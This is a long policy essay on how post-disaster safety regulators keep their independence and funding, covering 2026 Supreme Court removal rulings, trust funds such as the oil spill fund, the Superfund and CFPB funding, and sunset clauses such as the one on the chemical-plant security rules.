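A fixed term protects a commissioner only if the president cannot end it early. Many statutes therefore allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", a restriction the Supreme Court upheld in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud, without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

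The Supreme Court ruled against her, 6–3, in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, overruling what remained of the 1935 precedent. The majority held that the president must be able to remove at will any official who exercises his executive power. It identified three such powers at the commission: making rules that bind the public, enforcing them through its own hearings, and suing in court on behalf of the United States. An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that members of any commission with even one of these powers now presumably serve at will. Almost any effective safety regulator would have at least one of them.

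The Supreme Court majority argued that shielding an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress, which is close to Lewis's explanation of why such agencies last longer. Lewis treated this as a source of stability that weakens accountability to voters, while the Court treated it as a constitutional defect. Harry Truman held both opinions at different times, arguing for scattered transport agencies as a senator and then complaining as president that they made a coherent policy impossible.

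On the same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept the protection for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while her case continues. They held that governors can be removed only for a cause that courts can review, and only after notice and a chance to respond. They also upheld the protection itself, reasoning that the first national banks, founded in 1791 and 1816, had been similarly free of presidential control.

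The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the central bank as the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for founding-era models when other officials claim the same treatment. A regulator of chemical plants or software would struggle to find such a model.

Congress can still use much of Lewis's list. It can create an agency by statute, and neither ruling dealt with exemptions from OMB review. That exemption may be less useful than it was, because a commissioner whom the president can fire will hesitate to ask Congress for money the president opposes. A fixed term still limits how long a commissioner may stay, but it no longer guarantees any time in office.

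Party caps remain in force for now, although the essay on Notice & Comment expects challenges to them. Berry (2026), in *Supreme Court Ends the Ninety-Year Experiment of Independent Agencies*, welcomes the ruling but notes that the president still needs the Senate's consent for new commissioners and generally cannot fill seats with acting officials in the meantime. Berry predicts that most commissions will end up with three Republicans and two empty seats, since a party cap stops the president from appointing a fourth Republican but nothing requires him to appoint a Democrat.

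Lewis's formula gives a rough estimate of how long agencies would last if fixed terms and party caps stopped having any effect and everything else worked as before. A statutory commission exempt from OMB review would have a 38 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, down from 80 per cent. A single-headed agency with the same statute and exemption would have a 57 per cent chance. This is only a stress test, since nobody knows how agencies will fare under the new law, but it weakens the old presumption in favour of commissions.

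Commissions still have one advantage over agencies with a single head. A president who fires a single head can often install an acting replacement at once, whereas firing a commissioner leaves that seat empty and the other commissioners in place. Single heads had already lost removal protection in a 2020 ruling on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several things Congress could still do: take back some of an agency's powers, prescribe detailed procedures, require more than a bare majority for decisions, or set a quorum, which is the minimum number of members who must be present. A quorum gives the Senate some leverage, because it can keep the agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees.

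A quorum requirement could easily backfire for a safety regulator, because a president who wants less enforcement can fire enough members to break the quorum and then nominate nobody. Quorums and supermajorities help people who want to stop an agency from acting, which is usually what a safety regulator's opponents want. A drafter who includes a quorum should probably confine it to new rules and major penalties, and let career staff continue inspections and investigations without one.

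### Investigators after the ruling

The Court did not decide whether members of a purely investigative board can be protected from removal, but its reasoning may allow it. The Court said that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature".

The National Transportation Safety Board is the obvious test. It investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents but has no regulatory authority, and it has nearly everything on Lewis's list, including party balance and an exemption from normal OMB review. CBS News' *Trump White House fires Biden-appointed vice chair of NTSB* reported that the White House fired the board's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, leaving four members. Brown sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*,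 the judge paused his job-protection claim until the Supreme Court ruled on Slaughter's case, but let a separate claim of racial discrimination go ahead.

In March 2026 the White House fired a second member of the NTSB, Todd Inman, alleging misconduct. Inman called the firing a political hit job. The board had more than 1,000 investigations open at the time, according to *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026). Even if the courts eventually rule that investigators are different, the board will have been short of members for a long time by then.

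The Chemical Safety Board has a more precarious history. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India and a series of explosions at American plants. It has five seats with five-year terms. It investigates the causes of chemical accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot issue rules or fines. It existed only on paper for its first seven years and began work in 1998, after Congress provided money. When a statute creates an agency without funding it, supporters still have to secure the money later, when memory of the disaster may have faded.

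The board has repeatedly faced abolition since 2017. The first Trump administration proposed eliminating its funding in every annual budget, and the second has revived the idea. Congress has continued to fund the board, providing 14 million dollars for 2026. The statute requires the board to send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, so legislators can see how much the board thinks it needs even when the president requests nothing.

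Lewis's formula gives a statutory commission with fixed terms and no party cap about a 27 per cent chance of lasting the 28 years from 1998 to 2026. If the simultaneous budget request counts as an exemption from normal OMB review, the figure is 66 per cent. The board's survival is therefore either mildly surprising or roughly what one would expect, depending on how that request is coded. Evidence on small agencies from Boin and his colleagues suggests that the board's size is a weakness. But its 14 million dollar budget is too small to tempt a legislator looking for savings, and legislators who closed the board would have to explain the decision after the next explosion.

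The annual fight also harms the board in ways that are harder to see. Experienced investigators have reason to look for work elsewhere when their employer may close within the year. From May 2020 until well into the following year, the board had only one of its five members. It could still issue reports because its own rules count whoever is in office as a quorum when fewer than three members remain. But this left one person to approve findings that Congress had meant five people to debate.

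### How to spot a hollow agency

A list of existing agencies would have included the Chemical Safety Board even in the years before it had any staff. *Dismantling Independence*, a report by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, distinguishes erosion in the legal protections, membership and norms of federal boards and commissions. Membership is the easiest to check, because the law sets the number of seats and the agency's website usually names the people in them. A vacancy of a few months is normal, but several vacancies with no nominees suggest that somebody wants the seats empty.

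It also matters how many members the agency needs in order to act, and what stops when it has fewer. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had too few members to decide appeals from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of cases piled up. Yet Lewis's formula would place it among the safest designs, because it is on his list of agencies with a budget exemption and also has a statute, fixed terms and a party cap. In his data, an agency in that condition would count as surviving the whole time.

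The number of inspectors for each site they cover is a more useful measure than total headcount, because an agency can lose the engineers and inspectors who do the work while its headcount stays the same. The chemical security programme lost most of its staff in a single year, but that was after its legal authority had lapsed. A regulator that keeps its powers is more likely to shrink gradually, as vacant posts go unfilled.

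Inspections and finished investigations are closer to what the public wants from a safety agency, but they also need careful interpretation. Fines may fall because companies have improved or because inspectors have stopped looking. The number of inspections may hold steady because each one has become shorter. A combination of fewer inspectors, longer gaps between visits and a growing backlog is worrying if the number of accidents has not fallen. It also helps to compare what the agency spent with what the legislature gave it, since unspent money at the end of the year can be a sign that the executive is holding the agency back.

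A drafter can make this easier by requiring the agency to publish these figures every year with the same breakdown. That would not prevent hollowing out, but the agency's defenders could use the figures to point it out before the next accident.

### Japan and Britain

Agencies outside the United States face different dangers. After the accident at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012. It has a chair and four commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints for five-year terms with parliament's consent. In its formal design, it is the kind of commission that Lewis's data support, except that it has no party cap.

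The new authority's most effective protection may be that operators need it to function in order to run their reactors. Japan's reactors had shut down after the accident, and none could restart for good until the authority had found that the reactor met stricter standards. If the authority lost its staff or its quorum, the reactors awaiting approval would stay off. This reverses the usual position, in which a weak regulator suits the companies it supervises. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, at the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

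The authority has nevertheless lost responsibility for the limit on how long reactors can operate. After the accident, parliament limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20, and put the limit in the law that the authority enforces. In 2023 parliament moved the limit to an electricity law under the industry ministry and allowed operators to exclude years in which a reactor had been shut down. The authority's commissioners accepted the change by four votes to one, although they normally decide by consensus. The authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe, and its structure has not changed, but a rule made in response to the disaster has returned to the ministry that lost responsibility for nuclear safety in the reform.

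Britain created its Building Safety Regulator after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. The Building Safety Act of 2022 placed it inside the Health and Safety Executive, which had long regulated workplace safety, so the new regulator started with an experienced parent body. Since October 2023, developers of high-rise housing have needed the regulator's approval before they start building, a system of prior approval like Japan's.

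The British case shows that this arrangement requires enough specialists to decide applications on time. The regulator was supposed to decide applications for new buildings within 12 weeks, but it was short of specialists, and many applications took more than half a year. Developers blamed it for holding up housing that the government had promised to build. A rule that stops work until an official approves it is strong protection only while approvals arrive in reasonable time. Long delays turn more people against the rule, and some of their complaints are fair.

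The government responded in 2025 by adding staff and speeding up the process, but it kept the requirement for approval. In January 2026 it used regulations, rather than a new act of Parliament, to move the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive to a new body under the housing ministry. Under the definitions that Boin and his colleagues used for the New Deal, the move would count as the birth of a new organisation, although the new body took over the same duties for the same buildings. It may matter more that the regulator now answers to the ministry responsible for getting more homes built, much as Japan's old nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

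## Paying for the rules: trust funds and earmarked levies

An agency must pay inspectors to enforce even a well-drafted statute, and most American agencies must ask Congress for the money every year. Legislators can let an agency rely less on these requests by giving it a dedicated fund, usually financed by a levy on the industry that creates the hazard. They hope the agency's work will then continue after the public loses interest.

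These funds have a mixed record in the United States. The oil spill fund grew to nearly $10 billion, but Congress let the tax that financed it expire at the end of 2025. The Superfund, which pays to clean up abandoned toxic waste, went more than 26 years without the taxes created to finance it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, gets its money outside the annual budget, but in 2025 its acting director tried to stop drawing on that money.

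### The choices in designing a fund

A levy usually falls on something easy to count. According to the fuel trade group NEFI's *Oil Spill Tax To Expire December 31, 2025* (2025), refinery operators and importers paid the oil spill tax on each barrel, whether or not they had ever spilled any. Drafters can instead rely on penalties from companies that cause accidents, which seems fairer, but that money arrives only after something has gone wrong. Using general revenue provokes no particular industry, but the rules must then compete with every other programme for funding.

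Legislators also have to decide whether to give the levy an expiry date. If they do, veto points make the levy harder to renew, as they did with the chemical-plant rules.

Tax receipts can flow into a trust fund automatically but still need an annual vote before an agency may spend them. A permanent appropriation lets the agency spend the money without that vote. Without one, the agency can run short of money even when its fund has a large balance.

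Many funds also limit what they will pay for a single event, so that one disaster cannot empty them. The victims of a very large disaster then get less, and inflation reduces the real value of a limit set in fixed dollars. The drafter also has to decide what happens to unspent money. If it stays in the fund and earns interest, it can pay for the work in years when revenue is low, but the balance also gives legislators a reason to stop the levy.

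| | Oil spill fund | Superfund | CFPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Oil refiners and importers until 2025; companies that spill | Oil and chemical companies; polluters; general revenue | The Federal Reserve, from its earnings |
| Does the levy expire? | Yes, most recently in 2025 | Chemical tax in 2031; oil tax never | There is no levy |
| Does spending need a yearly vote? | Only above 150 million dollars | Not for tax receipts since 2022 | No |
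| Limit | 1.5 billion dollars per spill | States share the cost of long-term cleanups | A yearly cap tied to the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses |
| Unspent money | Stays and earns interest | Stays and earns interest | Stays available to the bureau |

### Where an earmark gets its force

In *Putting Trust in the U.S. Budget* (2000), Eric Patashnik examines why American governments run so many programmes through trust funds. He treats these funds as an answer to the commitment problem, because they can make a later cut look like a broken promise.

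A federal trust fund has less legal protection than its name suggests. In a private trust, the trustee owes legal duties to the beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustee spends the money on something else. A federal trust fund is an account at the Treasury, and Congress can lower its tax, change its purpose or close it by passing an ordinary law. Its protection is mostly political. Workers who have paid payroll taxes for decades believe they have earned their pensions, and drivers who pay fuel tax expect roads in return, so a legislator who diverts the money has to answer to them.

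That protection depends on the payers wanting what the money buys. A chemical company gets very little from a tax that cleans up somebody else's abandoned dump. The people who live beside the dump want the cleanup, but they don't pay the tax and have no special reason to care whether industry or the Treasury funds it. On Patashnik's reasoning, such a tax should be much easier to lose than a payroll tax. Most levies that follow a disaster are like this, because they are meant to make an industry pay for harm to other people.

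An earmark also covers only the money in the fund. Congress can cut a programme's ordinary budget by the amount the new levy raises, leaving the programme with no more money than before.

### The oil spill fund

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986, but the law authorised no spending from it, and the tax meant to finance it did not start because a required condition had not been met. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The tax began on 1 January 1990 at 5 cents a barrel, and later that year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which set out how the fund would work.

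Under the act, the Coast Guard can pay for a cleanup immediately and then recover the cost from whoever caused the spill. The company responsible is liable for cleanup and certain damages, generally up to a limit. If it pays more than its limit, it can ask the fund to reimburse the difference. Oil companies therefore get some benefit from the fund, which makes it a partial exception to the problem with levies on polluters. But once the fund has enough money to cover such claims, the companies gain little by continuing to pay into it.

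The tax has stopped four times. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2018) and its 2025 successor of the same title between them give the dates:

| Tax in force | Years |
|---|---|
| 1 January 1990 to 31 December 1994 | 5.00 |
| 1 April 2006 to 31 December 2017 | 11.75 |
| 1 March 2018 to 31 December 2018 | 0.83 |
| 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2025 | 6.00 |
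| Total | 23.58 |

The tax was in force for 65.5 per cent of the 36 years from the start of 1990 to the end of 2025. Three of the four gaps began after 2017, and two of those lasted a year or less. The first gap lasted more than 11 years and did the most damage. By 2006 the fund's balance had fallen to 485 million dollars, less than half of the 1 billion that the law then allowed it to spend on one spill. A large spill that year from a company that could not pay could have emptied the fund.

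Congress revived the tax each time as part of a much larger bill, such as the Energy Policy Act of 2005 or a package of annual appropriations. The tax seems to have had enough support to be added to a bill that was already moving, but not to pass on time as a separate bill. Both parties proposed making it permanent at different times. The first Trump administration's 2019 budget proposed a tax with no termination date, and members of the 2023–2024 Congress introduced bills for a permanent tax of 10 cents. Neither proposal became law.

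Congress has not revived the tax since it last expired, as far as published tax guidance shows. The IRS notice *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) says the rate will not apply in 2026 unless Congress changes the law, and The Tax Adviser still listed the tax as expired in June.

The fund can operate without the tax for now because its balance grew from 485 million dollars in 2006 to 9.6 billion at the end of fiscal year 2024. Between fiscal years 2007 and 2017 the tax brought in 5.17 billion dollars, about 61 per cent of the fund's receipts. Most of the rest came from penalties and from costs recovered after spills, above all the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, in which a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico released more than 100 million gallons of oil. The fund received 137 million dollars in fines and penalties in the eight years before that spill and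 1.9 billion in the eight years after it. Under its settlement, BP will keep paying the fund 76 million dollars a year until 2031.

Interest has become even more important. In fiscal year 2024 the fund earned 362 million dollars on its balance, more than Congress had been appropriating from it in recent years. With BP's payments, the fund takes in about 438 million dollars a year without any tax. It should therefore keep growing if spills and interest rates stay roughly as they are, but rates may change. From 2007 to 2017, when rates were mostly very low and the balance was smaller, the fund earned only 277 million dollars in interest in total.

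Whether the tax's lapse matters depends on what the fund is for. The Congressional Research Service describes two possible purposes, covering all but the most extreme spills or paying promptly for a catastrophe without burdening taxpayers. The fund is large enough for the first but too small for the second. BP and its partners paid about 67 billion dollars over Deepwater Horizon, seven times the fund's balance. If a company without BP's money had caused that spill, the fund could have contributed at most 1.5 billion dollars under today's cap, or about 2 per cent of what BP and its partners paid. Continuing the tax would not have raised that maximum, because the cap sets it.

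An opinion article in Common Dreams calls the expiry a needless gift to an industry for which the tax amounted to about 0.1 per cent of annual revenue. The tax raised around 500 million dollars a year and was probably not a serious burden, but the fund probably didn't urgently need the money either, since it earns more than it spends. A better reason to keep the tax is that Congress took more than 11 years to restore it the first time, and may be slow again if a large spill or low interest rates run the balance down.

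### How a fund drifts

Inflation has eroded both the fund's limit per spill and its tax. The limit stood at 1 billion dollars from 1990 until Congress raised it to 1.5 billion in a defence bill in 2022. Consumer prices had more than doubled by then, so the new limit was worth less than the original. The tax was 5 cents in 1990, which had about the buying power of 12 cents in 2025, when the rate was 9 cents.

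In 2011 the IRS concluded that crude from oil sands, a heavy form of petroleum, did not count as "crude oil" for the tax. The fund must still pay when this oil spills, because the Oil Pollution Act covers oil "of any kind or in any form". So companies handling it had the fund's protection without paying the tax. Legislators have introduced bills to close the gap.

In an emergency, spending rules can matter more than any of this. Only $150 million a year can leave the fund automatically, and anything more requires an ordinary appropriation. At that rate, reaching the cap for one large spill would take ten years. Congress would presumably vote for more after a disaster, when attention is high, so the automatic money matters most for small spills and for the first days of large ones, before Congress can vote.

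### What happened when the Superfund lost its taxes

Congress created the Superfund in 1980, after residents of Love Canal in New York State learned that their neighbourhood stood on a chemical dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs it. The law makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, and the fund covers sites where the polluter has disappeared or has no money. Oil and chemical companies paid taxes into it, and from 1986 larger corporations in every industry also paid a small income tax.

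All these taxes expired at the end of 1995. The programme had savings and did not use up the last of its tax receipts until 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (2025). After that it depended mainly on transfers from general revenue, so taxpayers in general paid most of what the polluters did not. But the programme remained in law throughout and kept its staff, liability rules and list of sites.

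Superfund cleanup slowed down. The number of sites that the EPA finished and removed from its priority list generally declined between 1999 and 2013. GAO's *Superfund* (2025) reports that the programme's appropriations fell from about $2.6 billion in fiscal year 1999 to $537 million in 2024, although the 2024 figure excludes new tax money that had begun to replace appropriations.

Losing the taxes probably contributed to the slowdown, but it is unclear how much. EPA officials blamed smaller appropriations, but they also said that the remaining sites were more complicated and took longer, as one would expect if the agency had finished the easier sites first. Appropriations were already falling from 1999, while the fund still had tax receipts to spend. Congress had always voted each year on how much the programme could use, so it could have cut spending with the taxes in force or maintained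 it without them. There is also no similar programme that kept its taxes over the same years to use as a comparison.

There is better evidence that a shortage of money delayed particular sites. By 2021 the EPA had a backlog of 49 sites awaiting construction funds. That year's infrastructure law gave the programme $3.5 billion, and the EPA cleared the backlog in fiscal year 2022. But the money was a one-off transfer from general revenue, and most of it was available before the new taxes had raised much. The episode shows that money speeds up cleanup, whatever its source, but it provides little evidence on whether an earmarked tax is the best way to supply it.

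Congress brought back two of the taxes in separate laws. The chemical tax returned in July 2022 at double its old rates and expires at the end of 2031. The oil tax returned in January 2023 at 16.4 cents a barrel, rises with inflation, and has no end date. Congress also let the EPA spend the receipts without a further vote, a considerable improvement on the original design.

Earmarking the new taxes protected only one part of the programme's budget. Supporters had intended the taxes to add to the EPA's yearly appropriation for the programme, but Congress cut that appropriation by 744.5 million dollars for fiscal year 2024. The EPA released 696.2 million dollars of tax receipts that year, which roughly offset the cut. Polluting industries were paying a larger share of the programme's costs, as supporters wanted, but its regular budget was hardly any larger.

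Congress had also relied on a forecast that proved far too high. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) reports that just over 1.2 billion dollars was available for 2024, less than half of the 2.5 billion that officials had expected. Most of the gap came from the chemical tax, which raised 473 million dollars against a forecast of nearly 1.7 billion, perhaps because companies struggled with unfinished tax guidance or stopped importing some products. A legislature should probably see a few years of receipts from a new levy before using it to replace ordinary appropriations.

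### Two taxes on the same barrel

The oil spill tax and the Superfund oil tax are unusually comparable because they are two parts of a single rate in the same section of the tax code, and the same companies pay both on the same barrels. The IRS had set the combined rate for 2026 at 27 cents a barrel, with 18 cents for the Superfund and 9 cents for oil spills. When the year began, companies owed only the 18 cents, because only the oil spill tax had an end date.

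In 2023, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, supported a bill to repeal the Superfund tax. Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey reintroduced the bill in February 2026 (Borst, 2026, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*). By then, Republicans had controlled Congress and the presidency for a year and had passed a very large tax law, but the Superfund tax remained. The oil spill tax, by contrast, ended without Congress having to pass a bill.

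The comparison favours levies without end dates, but the evidence is limited. The permanent Superfund tax has lasted less than four years, much less than the oil spill tax's longest run. The Superfund also needs its revenue more. Repeal would cost the government an estimated 10.5 billion dollars over about ten years, which budget writers would have to replace, whereas the oil spill fund had plenty of money when its tax expired.

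### A regulator that refused its money

Congress went further in protecting the budget of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) than it had with either fund. The bureau supervises banks and lenders and enforces consumer finance law. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its director decides how much money the bureau reasonably needs and requests it from the Federal Reserve, which pays out of its "combined earnings" up to a cap. Congress does not vote on the amount. Because the Federal Reserve earns most of its income from interest on its bonds, the bureau's funding did not depend on a levy that industry could lobby against.

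Opponents went to court instead, arguing that the Constitution requires Congress to control the bureau's spending more closely. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). It held that a law naming a source of money and a purpose is a valid appropriation, even if Congress does not renew it every year.

That ruling left Congress free to change the cap by passing a law. The cap was originally 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses in 2009, adjusted for inflation. In July 2025 Congress lowered it to 6.5 per cent. It used budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority rather than the 60 votes out of 100 that bills usually need. An agency's money can therefore be easier to cut than its legal powers, even when the money comes from outside the annual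 budget.

The more serious attack came from inside the bureau. Russell Vought, the president's budget director, became its acting director in February 2025. On his first full day, he told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter, saying its balance of $711.6 million was excessive, according to Banking Dive. The bureau thus had plenty of money, but during 2025 its employees were mostly forbidden to work, and much of the work they did reversed earlier work, according to California Insider's *Judge blocks White House's attempt to defund consumer watchdog agency*.

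In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, argued that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022 because it was paying more interest than it earned, so on this reading it had nothing to give the bureau. Without new funding, the bureau would have run out of money in early 2026.

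Judge Amy Berman Jackson, in Washington, rejected the argument on 30 December 2025. She noted that the Federal Reserve had kept funding the bureau throughout its own losses and was still willing to pay, and said the administration had manufactured the shortage. Vought requested 145 million dollars ten days later but said he disagreed with her.

A second judge, Edward Davila in California, reached the same conclusion on 13 March 2026. According to Kaplinsky (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules CFPB Must Continue To Ask Federal Reserve For Funds*, Davila held that the bureau's director has no authority to decide what counts as another agency's earnings and must request whatever the bureau reasonably needs to perform its legal duties. Davila also pointed out that tying its funding to profits would tend to cut the bureau off during economic upheaval, when consumers need it most. His order has no end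 date. A third federal judge found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional in September, according to Kate Berry (2026) in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*.

The dispute over the bureau's staff has run alongside the one over its funding and remains unresolved. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90 per cent of employees, but Jackson blocked the plan in March 2025. The administration later proposed cutting about two thirds. In June 2026 the full federal appeals court in Washington refused to let that plan go ahead immediately and sent the case back to Jackson, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The court did not settle how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress has required by law.

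In July both sides agreed to pause the dispute until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director or until 3 January 2027, whichever comes first (Orrick, *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation*, 2026). The injunction still prevents mass layoffs during the pause, but staff can resign, and some probably will because the bureau said in May that it would move them all to Washington. A Senate committee approved the nominee, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 in September, and Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that the administration is leaving the decision about layoffs to him.

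### Making money lead to action

Secure funding lets an agency act but doesn't ensure that its leaders will choose to. The bureau's funding protected it well against a hostile Congress before 2025, but gave it little protection against a hostile director. The law that let the director obtain money without asking Congress also let the director decide how much to request. Since 2020 the president has been able to dismiss the director at will, so in practice the president controlled the request.

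A drafter could close part of this gap by having the money arrive each quarter under a fixed formula, without a request. The formula should also avoid terms the law doesn't define, such as "earnings". A phrase such as "total revenue before expenses" would have given the Office of Legal Counsel much less room to argue over the meaning.

Specific duties also help. Davila could order the bureau to request money because the law required it to perform particular functions that cost money. He would have had less to enforce if the law had merely permitted the bureau to supervise lenders. But a court can order an agency to request funds much more easily than it can make the agency investigate anyone, and a bureau can meet a list of duties with very little effort.

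Someone also has to be able to sue to defend the regulator. The bureau's employees brought the case before Jackson, and three community groups brought the one before Davila. More than 20 states sued separately, arguing that closing the bureau would cut off their access to data and systems that the law guarantees them (Oregon Department of Justice, 2025). A statutory right to a regulator's data gives states a practical reason to defend the regulator and helps them get into court.

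### Whether earmarking wastes money

Economists have long objected that earmarking commits money before anyone knows where it will be needed most. The oil spill fund holds billions of dollars that it may never use, while other programmes lack money. Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under George W. Bush, made a similar complaint about the Superfund in 2024. She told Bogardus and Borst that its unspent balance was due to grow from 5.5 billion to 6 billion dollars, and that the EPA should worry more about failing to spend its money than about lower tax receipts than expected.

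The waste is smaller than these balances suggest. The oil spill fund invests in Treasury securities, so it lends the government money that the government would otherwise have to borrow from someone else. A reserve for rare disasters should also be expected to go unused in most years. But this supports a reserve only as large as the claims it might plausibly face. The fund can pay at most 1.5 billion dollars per spill and has enough to pay that for six spills at once, so it is hard to justify a larger balance unless Congress also raises the limit.

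The other complaint is that dedicated money is not scrutinized. When Vought refused the bureau's funding, he said this money had long contributed to the bureau's "unaccountability". He had a point, because an agency that doesn't have to ask for money has fewer occasions to explain itself. A yearly vote lets legislators punish an agency for bad work, but they can also use it against good work that a powerful industry dislikes, without repealing anything or even holding a public debate.

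Congress can still scrutinize an agency whose money is secure by requiring audits, hearings and published accounts, and it can reduce that money when a majority wants to, as it did when it cut the bureau's cap in 2025. The oil spill fund uses a sensible compromise, in which a modest amount is always available and larger sums need a vote. The levy could work on a similar compromise, stopping automatically when the fund's balance passes a level set by the largest likely claim, adjusted for inflation, and starting again when the balance falls below it. This would spare companies from paying into a full fund, and supporters from having to find another large bill to revive the tax after a spill had emptied it.

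## Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Some post-disaster rules carry an expiry date, as the oil spill tax did. Legislators may add one because they are working fast and know they could be making mistakes, or because it wins over colleagues who would oppose a permanent law. Supporters then have to pass a renewal to keep the rule, rather than just block a repeal.

### How the default works against renewal

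Suppose that a bill must clear four veto points and has an even chance at each, so one bill in 16 becomes law. A permanent rule would survive 15 out of 16 attempts to repeal it, while a rule that needed renewing would survive one time in 16 in the same legislature. The difference arises because a failed bill leaves a permanent rule in force but lets an expiring one lapse.

Actual renewals succeed much more often than that, because most expiring laws have supporters. But an expiring law lasts only if every renewal succeeds. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a safety law expires every four years and each renewal has a 95 per cent chance of passing. After 20 years and five renewals, the law has a 77 per cent chance of still being in force (0.95⁵). A permanent law with a 1 per cent risk of repeal each year has an 82 per cent chance of lasting as long (0.99²⁰).

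This comparison overstates the expiring law's chance of survival, since Congress could also repeal it between deadlines. Adding the same 1 per cent yearly risk of repeal lowers that chance to 63 per cent. Shorter terms reduce it further. If the law came up for renewal every year, with a 95 per cent chance each time, it would have a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 renewals, even without any risk of repeal.

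An expiry date makes a law lapse unless it is renewed, which can be a good reason to use one when a law gives power to the president. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) points out that if a president vetoes a bill to take back a permanent power, Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the power is about to expire, one chamber can end it by refusing to renew it. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq, but the Senate did not vote on the bill, so the authorisation stayed in force. If the authorisation had been due to expire, the same House majority would have ended it by voting against renewal. However, some members might have voted differently if they had expected their votes to settle the matter.

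### The chemical-plant rules

Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards for three years in a 2006 spending law, and the Department of Homeland Security set up the programme in 2007. Congress then extended it at least four times, most recently in 2020.

By 2023 the programme covered about 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 American sites that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals. As GAO describes it, each high-risk plant had to meet 18 standards on matters such as fencing and cyber security, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. They found unmonitored alarm systems, mislabelled dangerous chemicals and workers without background checks. The department credited the programme with raising plants' security measures by almost 60 per cent, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*, and an association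 of specialty chemical makers urged senators to renew it.

When Rand Paul blocked the programme's renewal in the Senate, he also argued that compliance costs kept new firms out of the business. After the programme expired on 28 July 2023, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had run it, told about 3,300 plants (GAO later put the number at about 3,200) that the rules no longer bound them. CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* lists what the agency could no longer do, including inspect plants and require them to report their chemicals or carry out their security plans.

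The case for reviving the programme may be getting harder to make. GAO wanted to study the old inspection records, but CISA no longer keeps them in a form that auditors can use. CISA also hasn't assessed how the lapse affected security, and it cannot say which plants would count as high-risk today because plants no longer have to report their chemicals.

CISA and the companies that GAO interviewed agree that the worst loss is the check against the terrorist watchlist. The programme vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list, at a cost to CISA of about $500,000 a year. It is hard to say whether that was good value, because being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack, and nobody knows how many people the checks deterred. GAO recommended in September 2026 that CISA look for ways to offer voluntary checks. The department declined, and GAO acknowledges that a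 voluntary scheme without a regulatory programme could raise complicated legal and practical problems.

### Renewal without much reconsideration

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, a counterterrorism law. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Supporters of expiry dates for counterterrorism powers expected Congress to reconsider the powers once the panic was over. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that this mostly did not happen because supporters misjudged how the world would change before the deadline and overlooked how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. Berman also warns that an expiry date makes a sweeping law easier to pass by reassuring doubtful legislators, and that renewals then keep the law in place.

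Lauenroth argues that expiry dates are correlated with overreach but don't cause it. A frightened Congress might have passed the same powers without expiry dates. Neither side can easily prove its point, because nobody can test what Congress would have done in the autumn of 2001 if the proposed laws had been permanent.

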